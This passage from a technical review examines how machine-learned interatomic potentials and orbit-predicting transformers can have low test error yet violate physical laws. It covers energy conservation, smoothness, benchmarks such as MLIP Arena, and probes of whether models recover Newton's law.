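Inaccurate fields make the interval wider, but the true value for the stated equation always lies inside it. This holds for any input, whether or not it resembles the training data.

Dovelos tested neural networks whose outputs meet both conditions by construction. The intervals were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and 0.3% to 25% wide outside it. For comparison, Dovelos calculated 90% conformal intervals, which use a model's errors on held-out cases to estimate how far off a new prediction might be. Outside the training range, the conformal intervals missed the true value in all 14 tests.

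The method was less useful for Fourier neural operators, which predicted the potential point by point. Their intervals were valid but too wide to be informative, because small errors at closely spaced points can cause large errors in the slope of the potential, and the energy depends on the slope. The guarantee covers only the specified equation and conductivities. If a patient's heart tissue conducts differently, even a very narrow interval can miss the measured impedance.

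## Why do interatomic potentials with equal test error behave differently in simulation?

Conservation of energy is one of the most important physical constraints on an interatomic potential, because a simulation uses the potential millions of times in a row. A held-out test measures the error of each prediction separately, so two potentials can have the same average force error even though one keeps the energy of a simulated crystal steady and the other heats the crystal until it melts. The difference depends mainly on whether the forces all derive from a single energy function and whether that function is smooth, and average error doesn't measure either property.

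### Millions of steps in a row

In molecular dynamics, the widely used Verlet method calculates an atom's next position from its last two and the force F that the potential predicts:

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) = 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \frac{\Delta t^2}{m}\,\mathbf{F}(t)$$

Here m is the atom's mass and Δt is the time step, usually about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond). Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) point out in *Orb-v3* that many interesting processes take a nanosecond or longer, so simulating them takes millions of steps.

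Over many steps, a small bias matters more than a larger random error. Random energy errors of typical size δ partly cancel, so their total after n steps is about √n δ, while a constant error of δ per step adds up to nδ. After a million steps, the totals are about 1,000δ and 1,000,000δ. The mean absolute error can be the same in both cases because it doesn't include the signs of the errors.

In a simulation, the potential's earlier predictions also affect which configurations it is evaluated on, whereas a held-out test fixes them in advance. One inaccurate force prediction can push two atoms too close together, into a configuration unlike anything in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

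Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, ran simulations with nine potentials. SphereNet and GemNet-dT had the same average force error for ethanol, 1.7 meV/Å. GemNet-dT completed all five 300-picosecond runs, but SphereNet lasted only 33 picoseconds on average before a bond length was off by more than 0.5 Å. For liquid water, GemNet-T had the lowest force error but broke down after 25 picoseconds on average, while NequIP had about twice the error and completed every 500-picosecond run. Neither more training data nor a shorter time step made GemNet-T stable.

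Force error still helped predict how potentials behaved in simulation. NequIP had the lowest force error on all four small molecules in the study, and its simulations of them never broke down. For a solid lithium conductor, potentials with lower force errors generally predicted diffusion better.

### Forces with and without an energy

A force is conservative if it does no net work around any closed path:

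$$\oint \mathbf{F}\cdot d\mathbf{r} = 0$$

If a model calculates its forces as the negative derivative of an energy, F = −∂E/∂r, the work done between two configurations is the difference between their energies. A closed path starts and ends at the same configuration, so the work around it is zero, even if the energy is inaccurate. Some models instead predict the forces directly, as a separate output of the network, so the work around a closed path is not guaranteed to be zero.

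Suppose a direct-force model's error includes a small force of 0.01 eV/Å that pushes an atom around its resting position, which is well within the typical error of a good fit. Each lap around a circle of radius 0.1 Å adds 2π × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.006 eV, so after four laps the atom has gained about $k_BT$ of energy at room temperature. Real atoms don't move in circles, so the gain is usually slower, but it can continue for as long as the simulation runs.

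Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured this effect in liquid water. They trained two versions of a network called PET on the same data, one with conservative forces (force error 19.4 meV/Å) and one with direct forces (24.8 meV/Å). In simulations that should have kept the total energy constant, the water stayed near its starting temperature with the conservative version but heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond with the direct version. It heated up about ten times faster with Orb-v2, a general-purpose direct-force potential not trained specifically on water.

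Force labels contain little information about this fault. Forces are conservative only if the matrix of their derivatives is symmetric, so that moving atom i changes the force on atom j exactly as moving j changes the force on i:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial r_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial r_i}$$

For 30 atoms in three dimensions, the derivatives of the forces with respect to atomic positions form a 90 × 90 matrix, with 4,005 pairs of entries that must match for the forces to conserve energy. A DFT calculation normally supplies only the 90 forces, not their derivatives. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) write that a model can learn rotational symmetry from rotated copies of its training structures, but that they know of no equally simple way to teach energy conservation. A direct-force model has to learn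 it from training structures that happen to be close to each other.

Bigi and colleagues measured the asymmetry of this matrix on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 1. The direct version of PET scored only 0.004, but that was enough to cause the heating. The relative asymmetry was much larger between distant atoms, which may affect slow movements involving many atoms the most.

A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady, can remove the extra heat. But a thermostat strong enough to correct the average temperature almost completely also slowed diffusion in the water about fivefold. A gentler thermostat, which acts only on the total kinetic energy, left the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold and the oxygen atoms 10 degrees too hot. With Orb-v2, the hydrogen was 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen 70 degrees too cold, although the average temperature was within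 about one degree of the target.

### Why the energy must be smooth

Conservative forces are not enough to keep the energy constant, because a computer moves the atoms in steps of finite length. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, use a theorem about the Verlet method that limits the drift in total energy over a simulated time T:

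$$|E_{\text{total}}(T) - E_{\text{total}}(0)| \le C\,\Delta t^2 + C_N\,\Delta t^N\,T, \qquad 0 \le T \le \Delta t^{-N}$$

N is the highest order up to which the derivatives of the potential energy are continuous and bounded. The constants C and $C_N$ don't depend on the time step or the length of the run, but $C_N$ depends on how large the derivatives up to order N + 1 become. The first term is a fluctuation that does not grow with time, and the second is a drift that can grow for as long as the simulation runs.

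A smoother energy has a higher N, which makes the drift term much smaller. If the time step is 0.1 in units natural to the system and we ignore the constants, then with N = 2 the possible drift is 0.01 per unit of time, and the bound holds for 100 units of time. With N = 6, the possible drift is a millionth per unit of time, and the bound holds for a million units.

The Verlet method samples the force only once per step, so it can't follow a bump in the energy narrower than the distance an atom moves in that step. A sudden jump in the energy is worse. Many networks save time by letting each atom interact only with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, such as 30. When the 31st neighbour moves closer than the 30th, the network swaps one for the other, and the predicted energy changes abruptly. The forces come from the slope of the energy on either side of the jump and don't include the jump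 itself, so the potential energy changes without a matching change in the atoms' speed, and the total energy is no longer constant.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, and its constants are unknown for a real network. Fu and colleagues therefore test a potential in practice by running a simulation with a time step known to work with DFT. If the energy drifts, the potential's derivatives are probably too large or discontinuous.

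### Nine versions of one model

Fu and colleagues designed a potential called eSEN to pass this test, and trained versions of it that each differed in one design choice. They ran 81 simulations of transition metals (27 metals at three temperatures), with one atom missing from each crystal, and seven simulations of large molecules. Each simulation lasted 100 picoseconds, which is 20,000 steps for a metal and 100,000 for a molecule.

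All of these systems were outside the training data. The versions tested on metals had learned from MPtrj, which contains only crystals without such defects, and those tested on molecules had learned from a dataset of much smaller molecules called SPICE-MACE-OFF. The force errors on held-out data, in meV/Å, were:

| Version | Force error, MPtrj | Force error, SPICE | Conserved energy in metals? | Conserved energy in molecules? |
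|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard eSEN | 43.96 | 6.36 | Yes | Yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | 10.98 | No | No |
| Neighbour limit | 44.11 | 6.52 | No | No |
| No envelope function | 44.69 | 6.33 | No | No |
| 512 distance functions instead of 10 | 48.29 | 5.40 | No | Yes |
| Bessel distance functions | 44.83 | 5.54 | Yes | Yes |

An envelope function makes a neighbour's influence fade smoothly to zero at a fixed distance, here 6 Å for the metals. The distance functions encode the distance between two atoms as input to the network, and using many of them lets the energy vary more sharply.

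Three more versions did part of the calculation on a grid of directions. They had the lowest force errors on MPtrj, between 43.09 and 43.13, but the grid can break energy conservation. A finer grid reduced the problem.

On MPtrj, the direct-force version had a slightly lower force error than the standard one, so a researcher choosing by force error would have picked a model that does not conserve energy. The version without an envelope function also had a lower force error than the Bessel version, but only the Bessel version conserved energy. But on the molecules, the direct-force version's error was 73% higher than the standard version's, so the researcher would have had a clear warning. The neighbour limit and the missing envelope function caused no such increase on either dataset.

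Rhodes and colleagues found the same pattern in the Orb-v3 potentials, which have a different architecture. They compared four versions, with direct or conservative forces and with or without a neighbour limit. Only the version with conservative forces and no limit kept its energy constant, and the version with direct forces and a limit drifted most. They showed this on a single system, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

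A model can limit the number of neighbours without causing jumps. In *From Evaluation to Design*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) replaced the strict ranking of neighbours with a gradual one, so that a neighbour's influence fades as other atoms move closer.

### Is test error reliable once a potential passes?

Fu and colleagues' main claim is that test error predicts physical properties better among potentials that conserve energy. The properties they studied were thermal conductivity and several quantities that depend on a crystal's vibrations, such as its entropy. All of these depend on how the force changes when an atom moves. To calculate a vibration, a program typically displaces an atom by a small distance h and divides the change in force by h:

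$$k \approx -\frac{F(x+h) - F(x)}{h}$$

Suppose the errors in the two forces differ by 0.01 eV/Å. With h = 0.01 Å, the error in k is 1 eV/Å², which is large compared with the stiffness of many bonds. If both forces are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel and k is correct. The accuracy of k therefore depends on how quickly the force error changes with position, which the average force error doesn't measure. Thermal conductivity is even harder to predict because it depends on both the second and third derivatives of the energy.

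The standard score for thermal conductivity, $\kappa_{\text{SRME}}$, is a relative error for which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Among potentials trained on MPtrj, eqV2, which predicts forces directly, had an energy error of 0.036 eV per atom and a conductivity score of 1.676. MACE-MP-0, which derives its forces from an energy, had a larger energy error of 0.057 eV per atom but a much better conductivity score of 0.647. eSEN, trained with its standard recipe, had the best results on both, with an energy error of 0.033 eV per atom and a conductivity score of 0.340.

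Direct-force models also predicted vibrations badly when atoms were displaced by 0.01 Å. At 0.2 Å, the entropy error of eqV2 fell from 224 to 26 J/K/mol, because dividing the change in force by a larger displacement reduces the effect of roughness in the predicted forces. Fu and colleagues call this improvement deceptive. The individual vibration frequencies were still wrong, but their errors partly averaged out in the entropy.

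There is good evidence that conservation tests separate two kinds of potential, but the evidence for a strong correlation within the group that passes is weak. The paper's table of models trained on MPtrj has 11 entries, and at least three (Orb, eqV2 and CHGNet) failed the conservation test. With six models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in 20. The eSEN variants add points, but they share most of their design, and several had almost the same test error.

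Other entries in the same table fit the claim less well. MatRIS, DPA3 and AlphaNet had lower energy errors than MACE-MP-0, between 0.037 and 0.041 eV per atom, but worse conductivity scores, between 0.86 and 1.31. These models are consistent with the claim only if they would fail the conservation test. Among seven potentials with conservative forces that were trained on larger datasets, the rank correlation between energy error and conductivity score is about 0.3. Differences in training data may explain part of this weak correlation. These energy errors also come from a public leaderboard, not from the test set that Fu and colleagues used for their own comparison.

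More recent work supports a weaker version of the claim, that test error is useful for improving one well-behaved design. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports that the conductivity error of two architectures, NequIP and Allegro, fell almost exactly as a power law with the amount of training data. Researchers can also train on the curvature of the energy directly. *PFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning on vibrational data, which reduced one potential's conductivity error by 31%. By November 2026, the best conductivity score was 0.08, according to *ILMlip* (2026), compared with 0.170 for the best version of eSEN the year before.

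Fu and colleagues note that a model can fail the conservation test and still do well on some properties. The neighbour limit, the missing envelope function and the extra distance functions all greatly affected the conductivity score but had only a minor effect on the other vibrational properties.

### Two atoms in an empty box

*MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark of potentials, includes several tests that need no DFT reference. One places two atoms of the same element in an empty box and changes the distance between them, for elements across the periodic table. The energy should rise steadily as the atoms come very close together, and the predicted force should equal the negative slope of the predicted energy. For seven of the potentials, the results were:

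| Potential | Source of forces | Gap between force and energy slope (eV/Å) | Repulsion score (ideal: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterSim | Energy | 0.013 | −0.980 |
| MACE-MPA | Energy | 0.077 | −0.997 |
| CHGNet | Energy | 1.066 | −0.992 |
| eSEN | Energy | 1.170 | −0.692 |
| SevenNet | Energy | 34.005 | −0.986 |
| ORBv2 | Direct | 9.751 | −0.883 |
| eqV2 (OMat) | Direct | 15.477 | −0.880 |

The repulsion score is a rank correlation between distance and energy at short range. The results for SevenNet and eSEN are surprising. Both models derive their forces from an energy, so the gap between the force and the measured slope of the energy should be close to zero, but SevenNet's gap is the largest in the benchmark. *MLIP Arena* concludes that such potentials may be non-conservative in practice. A software fault is another possibility, because an exact derivative can differ from the measured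 slope only where the energy jumps or changes too sharply for the test's 0.01 Å spacing. A single average can't show which of these causes is responsible.

eSEN's low repulsion score is also hard to interpret. When the benchmark compressed 1,000 crystals instead of isolated pairs, eSEN was among the best. A pair of atoms in empty space is far from most training data, and errors in pair interactions may cancel in a crystal. DFT is itself unreliable at very short distances. But poor repulsion can matter at high pressure. ORBv2 and many earlier potentials could not sustain simulations in which the pressure rose to 500 gigapascals, and *MLIP Arena* attributes ORBv2's failures to the lack of a built-in repulsion term. Its successor, Orb-v3, includes one.

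*MLIP Arena* also tested whether energy drift carries simulations away from the training data. During constant-energy runs of 5 picoseconds, it measured how unusual each configuration was compared with those in MPtrj. With direct-force models, the configurations became steadily more unusual, and the energy errors grew with them. Potentials that derived their forces from an energy showed neither trend.

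Some stability tests can miss this fault. Another test in the benchmark simulated heating 120 random mixtures from 300 to 3,000 K and counted a run as valid if the structure still existed and its energy was finite. ILMlip completed 119 of the 120 runs and came second of ten models, behind ORBv2, a direct-force potential. The thermostat used in these runs could remove heat that the forces wrongly added.

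Liu and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation than a full simulation. They stretch and compress one bond in each of 485 molecules and compare the resulting changes in force with those from DFT. Their score correlates strongly with stability in simulations, and it detects false energy minima that average errors can miss. They expect larger datasets to make potentials smooth near equilibrium. Far from equilibrium, where data are scarcer, they think smoothness may also depend on the network's design. Their test moves atoms along only one line, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth energy.

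*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) treats many checks of this kind only as tests of the software when the potential computes forces by differentiating an energy and has exact symmetry built in.

### The case for direct forces

Direct forces are popular because they are fast. Calculating the derivative of an energy requires a second pass through the network, which typically makes each prediction two to three times slower. For a system of 1,000 atoms with no neighbour limit, Rhodes and colleagues measured 125 steps per second for Orb-v3 with direct forces and 28 with conservative forces. Limiting each atom to 20 neighbours raised the direct version's speed to 217 steps per second. The direct version with this limit was also the only model they compared that could handle 100,000 atoms without running out of memory.

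Faster models were not always less physically accurate. One direct-force version of Orb-v3 had a conductivity score of 0.348 (lower is better), compared with 0.412 for MACE-MPA-0, whose forces are conservative. But Rhodes and colleagues got this result by training the direct version on the predictions of their conservative version. When they trained it on the DFT data instead, it modelled the higher derivatives poorly. Another direct-force version, trained on a larger dataset but not on a conservative model's predictions, scored 0.575.

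Rhodes and colleagues also used a direct-force version to simulate an enzyme in water, with over 20,000 atoms, for more than 700 picoseconds. They saw no unphysical behaviour, although the system was far from the training data. This simulation used a thermostat. For constant-energy simulations, they recommend their conservative version without a neighbour limit.

Direct forces are also useful for pre-training. Fu and colleagues trained eSEN with direct forces for 60 passes through the data, removed the part of the network that predicted forces, and trained the rest with conservative forces for another 40 passes. The resulting model had a lower validation error than one trained with conservative forces for all 100 passes, and it took 40% less time to train.

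A simulation can combine the two kinds of force as well. Bigi and colleagues trained one network to predict both, used direct forces at each step, and applied a correction from the conservative forces every eight steps. If a conservative step takes F times as long as a direct one and the correction comes every M steps, the average cost relative to a purely direct simulation is

$$1 + \frac{F-1}{M}$$

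With F = 2 and M = 8, this is 1.125. In practice the slowdown was about 20%, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops the same idea with a small direct-force model distilled from a larger conservative one.

Larger datasets may narrow the gap further. DFT forces are conservative, so a direct-force model that fits them more accurately usually comes closer to conserving energy. *Orb* (2024) concedes that conservative models are better in principle, but argues that the best model after training need not be conservative. That may be true for finding stable structures, but in long simulations at constant energy, even a very small bias accumulates.

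### Fitting a law that is already known

With DFT data, nobody can write down the true energy function and compare a potential with it. Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, avoid this problem by generating the training data from simple formulas. One is the Lennard-Jones potential for argon, in which the energy of two atoms at a distance r is

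$$V(r) = \frac{4\varepsilon\,\sigma^{12}}{r^{12}} - \frac{4\varepsilon\,\sigma^{6}}{r^{6}}$$

The first term is a steep repulsion, the second is a weaker attraction, and σ is 3.504 Å. The other two formulas describe copper and silicon and include interactions among more than two atoms.

The study fitted three kinds of machine-learned potential to simulations of liquids and small clusters. Linear ACE is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the atomic positions, HDNNP is a small neural network with two hidden layers, and MACE is a much larger graph neural network. Each training set had 250 configurations. For argon, ACE had the lowest force error, followed by HDNNP and then MACE, but all three errors were exceptionally small. For copper, the errors were roughly equal. For silicon, MACE's error was less than a tenth of either of the others.

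The researchers then compared each potential with the formula by moving one atom away from another and recording the energy. The differences were much larger than the force errors suggested. MACE reproduced the curves well for all three materials. ACE matched the argon curve, but it made the attraction too weak for copper and added a false bump to the silicon curve. HDNNP was fairly accurate near the energy minimum but did not learn the repulsion at short range, although its force error for argon was lower than MACE's. In simulations of liquid argon and silicon, some of the HDNNP potentials were unstable.

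The formula for argon suggests why the force error did not predict the failure. At a distance of 0.8σ, the repulsive energy is about 0.44 eV, over 60 times $k_BT$ at the temperature of the liquid. Atoms therefore almost never come that close in the training data or in a test set generated in the same way. A potential without the repulsion can have low error on both, but in a simulation that uses it, nothing keeps the atoms apart.

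Training on small clusters instead of the liquid, so that atoms had fewer neighbours, also made the pair curves clearly more accurate while changing the force errors only modestly. For copper, however, all three potentials reproduced the structure of the liquid almost perfectly despite their different pair curves, so an error in the learned law doesn't always affect the property of interest.

Sandberg and colleagues are surprised that MACE, with so many adjustable weights, recovered the formulas even in configurations outside its training data. MACE also used far more energy than ACE in the copper simulation, an estimated 672 watt-hours compared with 7.

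## Does a model that predicts orbits know the law of gravitation?

When a known formula generates the data, researchers can check whether a model has recovered that formula, as Sandberg and colleagues did for argon. Planetary orbits allow the same check for gravitation. Kepler's first law says that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so an astronomer can predict its path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along it. An astronomer can also use Newton's law to calculate the force on the planet at each moment, then work out the motion from the force. For one planet and one star, the two methods predict the same positions, so accurate forecasts alone don't show whether a model uses Kepler's method, Newton's or neither.

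### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star between 0.5 and 5 times as massive as the Sun. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. The transformer received a series of positions, a week or six months apart, and learned to predict the next one. It predicted each coordinate by choosing one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), much as a language model chooses a word from its vocabulary.

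The transformer predicted orbits extremely well by ordinary standards. Its R² on held-out solar systems was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Repeating the last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against the spread of positions within an orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller for forecasts 100 steps ahead.

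### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Two orbits in the same state have the same future, whatever their past. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if a model has learned this, it should also use the state when it learns something new from a few examples. They call their test of this an inductive bias probe:

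1. Choose a random rule that gives an output for every state, and use it to label a small set of inputs.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, meaning that its training continues with the new output as the target.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 different rules, starting from the original model each time.
5. Check whether inputs in the same state tend to get the same prediction, and inputs in different states different ones.

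The probe measures only which inputs the model treats alike. It does not score individual predictions as right or wrong, because a small dataset does not determine the rule for many states.

When there are finitely many states and the output is 0 or 1, two scores are enough. If $m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, then

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \text{same state}\big]$$

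$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) \ne m_D(x') \mid \text{different states}\big]$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes one state from another. For example, suppose a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move left, move right or stay. The moves "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both leave it on square 2, while "right, right" takes it to square 3. Four fine-tuned copies of a model might make these predictions:

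| Copy | Right, right, left (square 2) | Stay, right (square 2) | Right, right (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four copies make the same prediction for both sequences that end on square 2, so R-IB is 0.75. When each of these sequences is compared with the one that ends on square 3, the predictions differ in three of the eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. A perfect model would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, since a random rule gives two squares the same output half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. Both scores are needed, because a model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

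Because the state of an orbit varies continuously, the researchers measured how far apart the transformer's predictions were for pairs of orbits. They compared these distances with those of a reference model that had direct access to the true state, and the two matched poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

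### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer on the force itself, which depends on the planet's mass $m_1$, the star's mass $m_2$ and the distance r between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They first fine-tuned it on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. Finally, they ran symbolic regression on five random samples of 1,000 of the transformer's predictions for the test systems:

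| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, so a simpler explanation may be that its predictions followed no short formula and the search returned whatever happened to fit each sample best. The second formula supports this explanation if its masses are in solar masses, as in the simulation, because 2.19 m₁ is then never more than about 0.002 and the formula is practically a constant. The table is therefore good evidence that the predictions followed no single simple law, but weaker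 evidence that they followed a different law for each sample.

To check that the task was possible, the researchers repeated it with a simple reference model, which looked up the two training cases with the most similar true states and used their forces. The search program recovered Newton's law from the reference model's predictions in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search program caused the earlier failure.

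The reference model had one large advantage, because the researchers gave it the masses. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, so nobody could work out the mass from the orbit. The two labelled moments from each test system make up for the missing mass only if the model being tested can connect them with the rest of that orbit.

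Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues largely answers this objection. They trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which visibly move around their common centre of mass. The ratio of their distances from that centre gives the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total, so the positions determine both masses. The transformer still did badly on the probe, and the formula for its force predictions was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$.

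The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which newer models have since replaced. They gave each model the positions from five solar systems and ten force values per system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the values at the other positions were poor.

### Legal moves without the board

The probe gave similar results outside physics. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on moves along the row of five squares. Their top choices were always legal, yet R-IB ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. In the board game Othello, over 99% of the networks' top choices were legal, while R-IB was between 0.56 and 0.70 and D-IB between 0.61 and 0.80.

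One explanation is that different Othello positions can have the same legal next moves, so telling them apart does little to help a network predict the next move. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often misplaced pieces but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

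The probe measures something real about how a network treats new tasks, but the results from Vafa and colleagues don't show that a better score brings better performance. They fine-tuned the networks on three new Othello tasks, such as saying which colour has more pieces. They report that networks with better probe scores did better, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). But these correlations are unsigned, and recalculating them from the published scores gives almost the same sizes with a minus sign, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. Noise also raises the ratio. An untrained network with a D-IB of 0.990 had a ratio of 23, and no other network exceeded 5. Pre-training raised the transformer's accuracy at naming the colour with more pieces from 75% to 96%, although its R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell.

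### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to its design. They made three changes, none of which required knowing the law of gravitation.

The first was to replace the 7,000 bins with continuous coordinates. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that start out random, so at first the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for the weighted sum of these numbers that best reproduced the true coordinate. Its R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Gravity depends on distance,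 which is hard to calculate from such distorted coordinates.

In small transformers trained on simple waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of training positions D and the number of bins V:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins and much more data, the improvement slowed, so more data alone might not have solved the problem.

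Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the errors that build up when a network uses its own predictions as inputs, as also happens in molecular dynamics. With continuous coordinates these errors can grow without limit, and some simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew away.

Their second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. The network then learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of noise worked best, and continuous coordinates then gave lower errors than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which fits the earlier finding.

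The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions that the transformer can use. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position depends on its last two positions and the star's pull:

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) - \Delta t^2\, GM\, \frac{\mathbf{r}(t)}{|\mathbf{r}(t)|^3}$$

Here M is the star's mass. This is the Verlet method from molecular dynamics, with gravity as the force. A network that can use only two positions cannot fit an ellipse by averaging over a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to calculate something like the last term.

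To find out what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe leaves the network unchanged and looks for a weighted sum of its internal values that matches a chosen quantity. They probed for the force, and also for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its direction and how elongated it is:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
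|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Lower |

At intermediate lengths, the networks changed steadily from Newtonian to Keplerian as the context grew.

### Choosing by error would have picked Kepler

The ellipse-fitting network had the lower prediction error, so a researcher who chose between the two models by that measure, as is usual, would have rejected the one from which the force could be recovered almost perfectly.

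Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Suppose each position is off by 0.01, in units where a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. The positions in their data are 0.2 time units apart, so a velocity calculated from two of them is off by about √2 × 0.01/0.2 ≈ 0.07, or 7% of the planet's speed. This error carries into the forecast, which moves further from the true orbit with each step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

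The ellipse-fitting network is the better choice for forecasting more planets of the same kind. It should do worse where orbits aren't ellipses, for example when another massive body passes nearby. Newton's law still gives the star's pull then, and one can add the other body's pull to it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned the mechanism will perform far better in situations unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

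There is also reason to doubt how Newtonian their short-context network is. Every orbit in their data had the same GM, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If the star's mass varied, as in the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not be enough, because they give only the planet's location and velocity. At least a third is needed to reveal its acceleration, and so the strength of the star's pull. The experiment therefore covers how gravity changes with distance but not with mass.

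The force probe may also succeed because the Verlet formula can be rearranged to give the force as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. If a network stores its two inputs and its prediction in a form that a linear probe can read, the probe will also find the force, however the network arrived at the prediction.

### Reading a network and retraining it

Liu and colleagues read the force from an unchanged network, while Vafa and colleagues retrained theirs and watched what it did. These methods can give opposite answers about the same kind of model. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of 109 million weights and tested both methods on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training distribution:

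| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the network already had. Its deeper layers changed most, and their internal values tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely than before, though they still tracked mass. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the Sun, so the network could reduce its error on this narrow set with shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

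This is a serious criticism of the test on our own solar system, where all the planets share one star. It doesn't explain the five strange formulas, which came from a model fine-tuned on 9,000 systems. Vafa and colleagues drew the masses of those systems' stars from the same wide range as in the original training.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues examined networks that predict the flow of gas in a supernova, though none did it well. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy failed, with an average error of 140% and a correlation of about 0.2. When they fine-tuned a whole network to predict this energy, the error fell to 18% and the correlation rose to 0.71. The network presumably learned to predict the energy during the fine-tuning.

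The linear probe's predictions, with a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 25%, are far from those of an exact law. For the real planets, the probe did poorly on Venus (a correlation of about 0.4) and misjudged the size of the force on Uranus by about 70%. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's output, the best formula contained the term 0.1/r², which has the right dependence on distance, but also a leftover term made of sines. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

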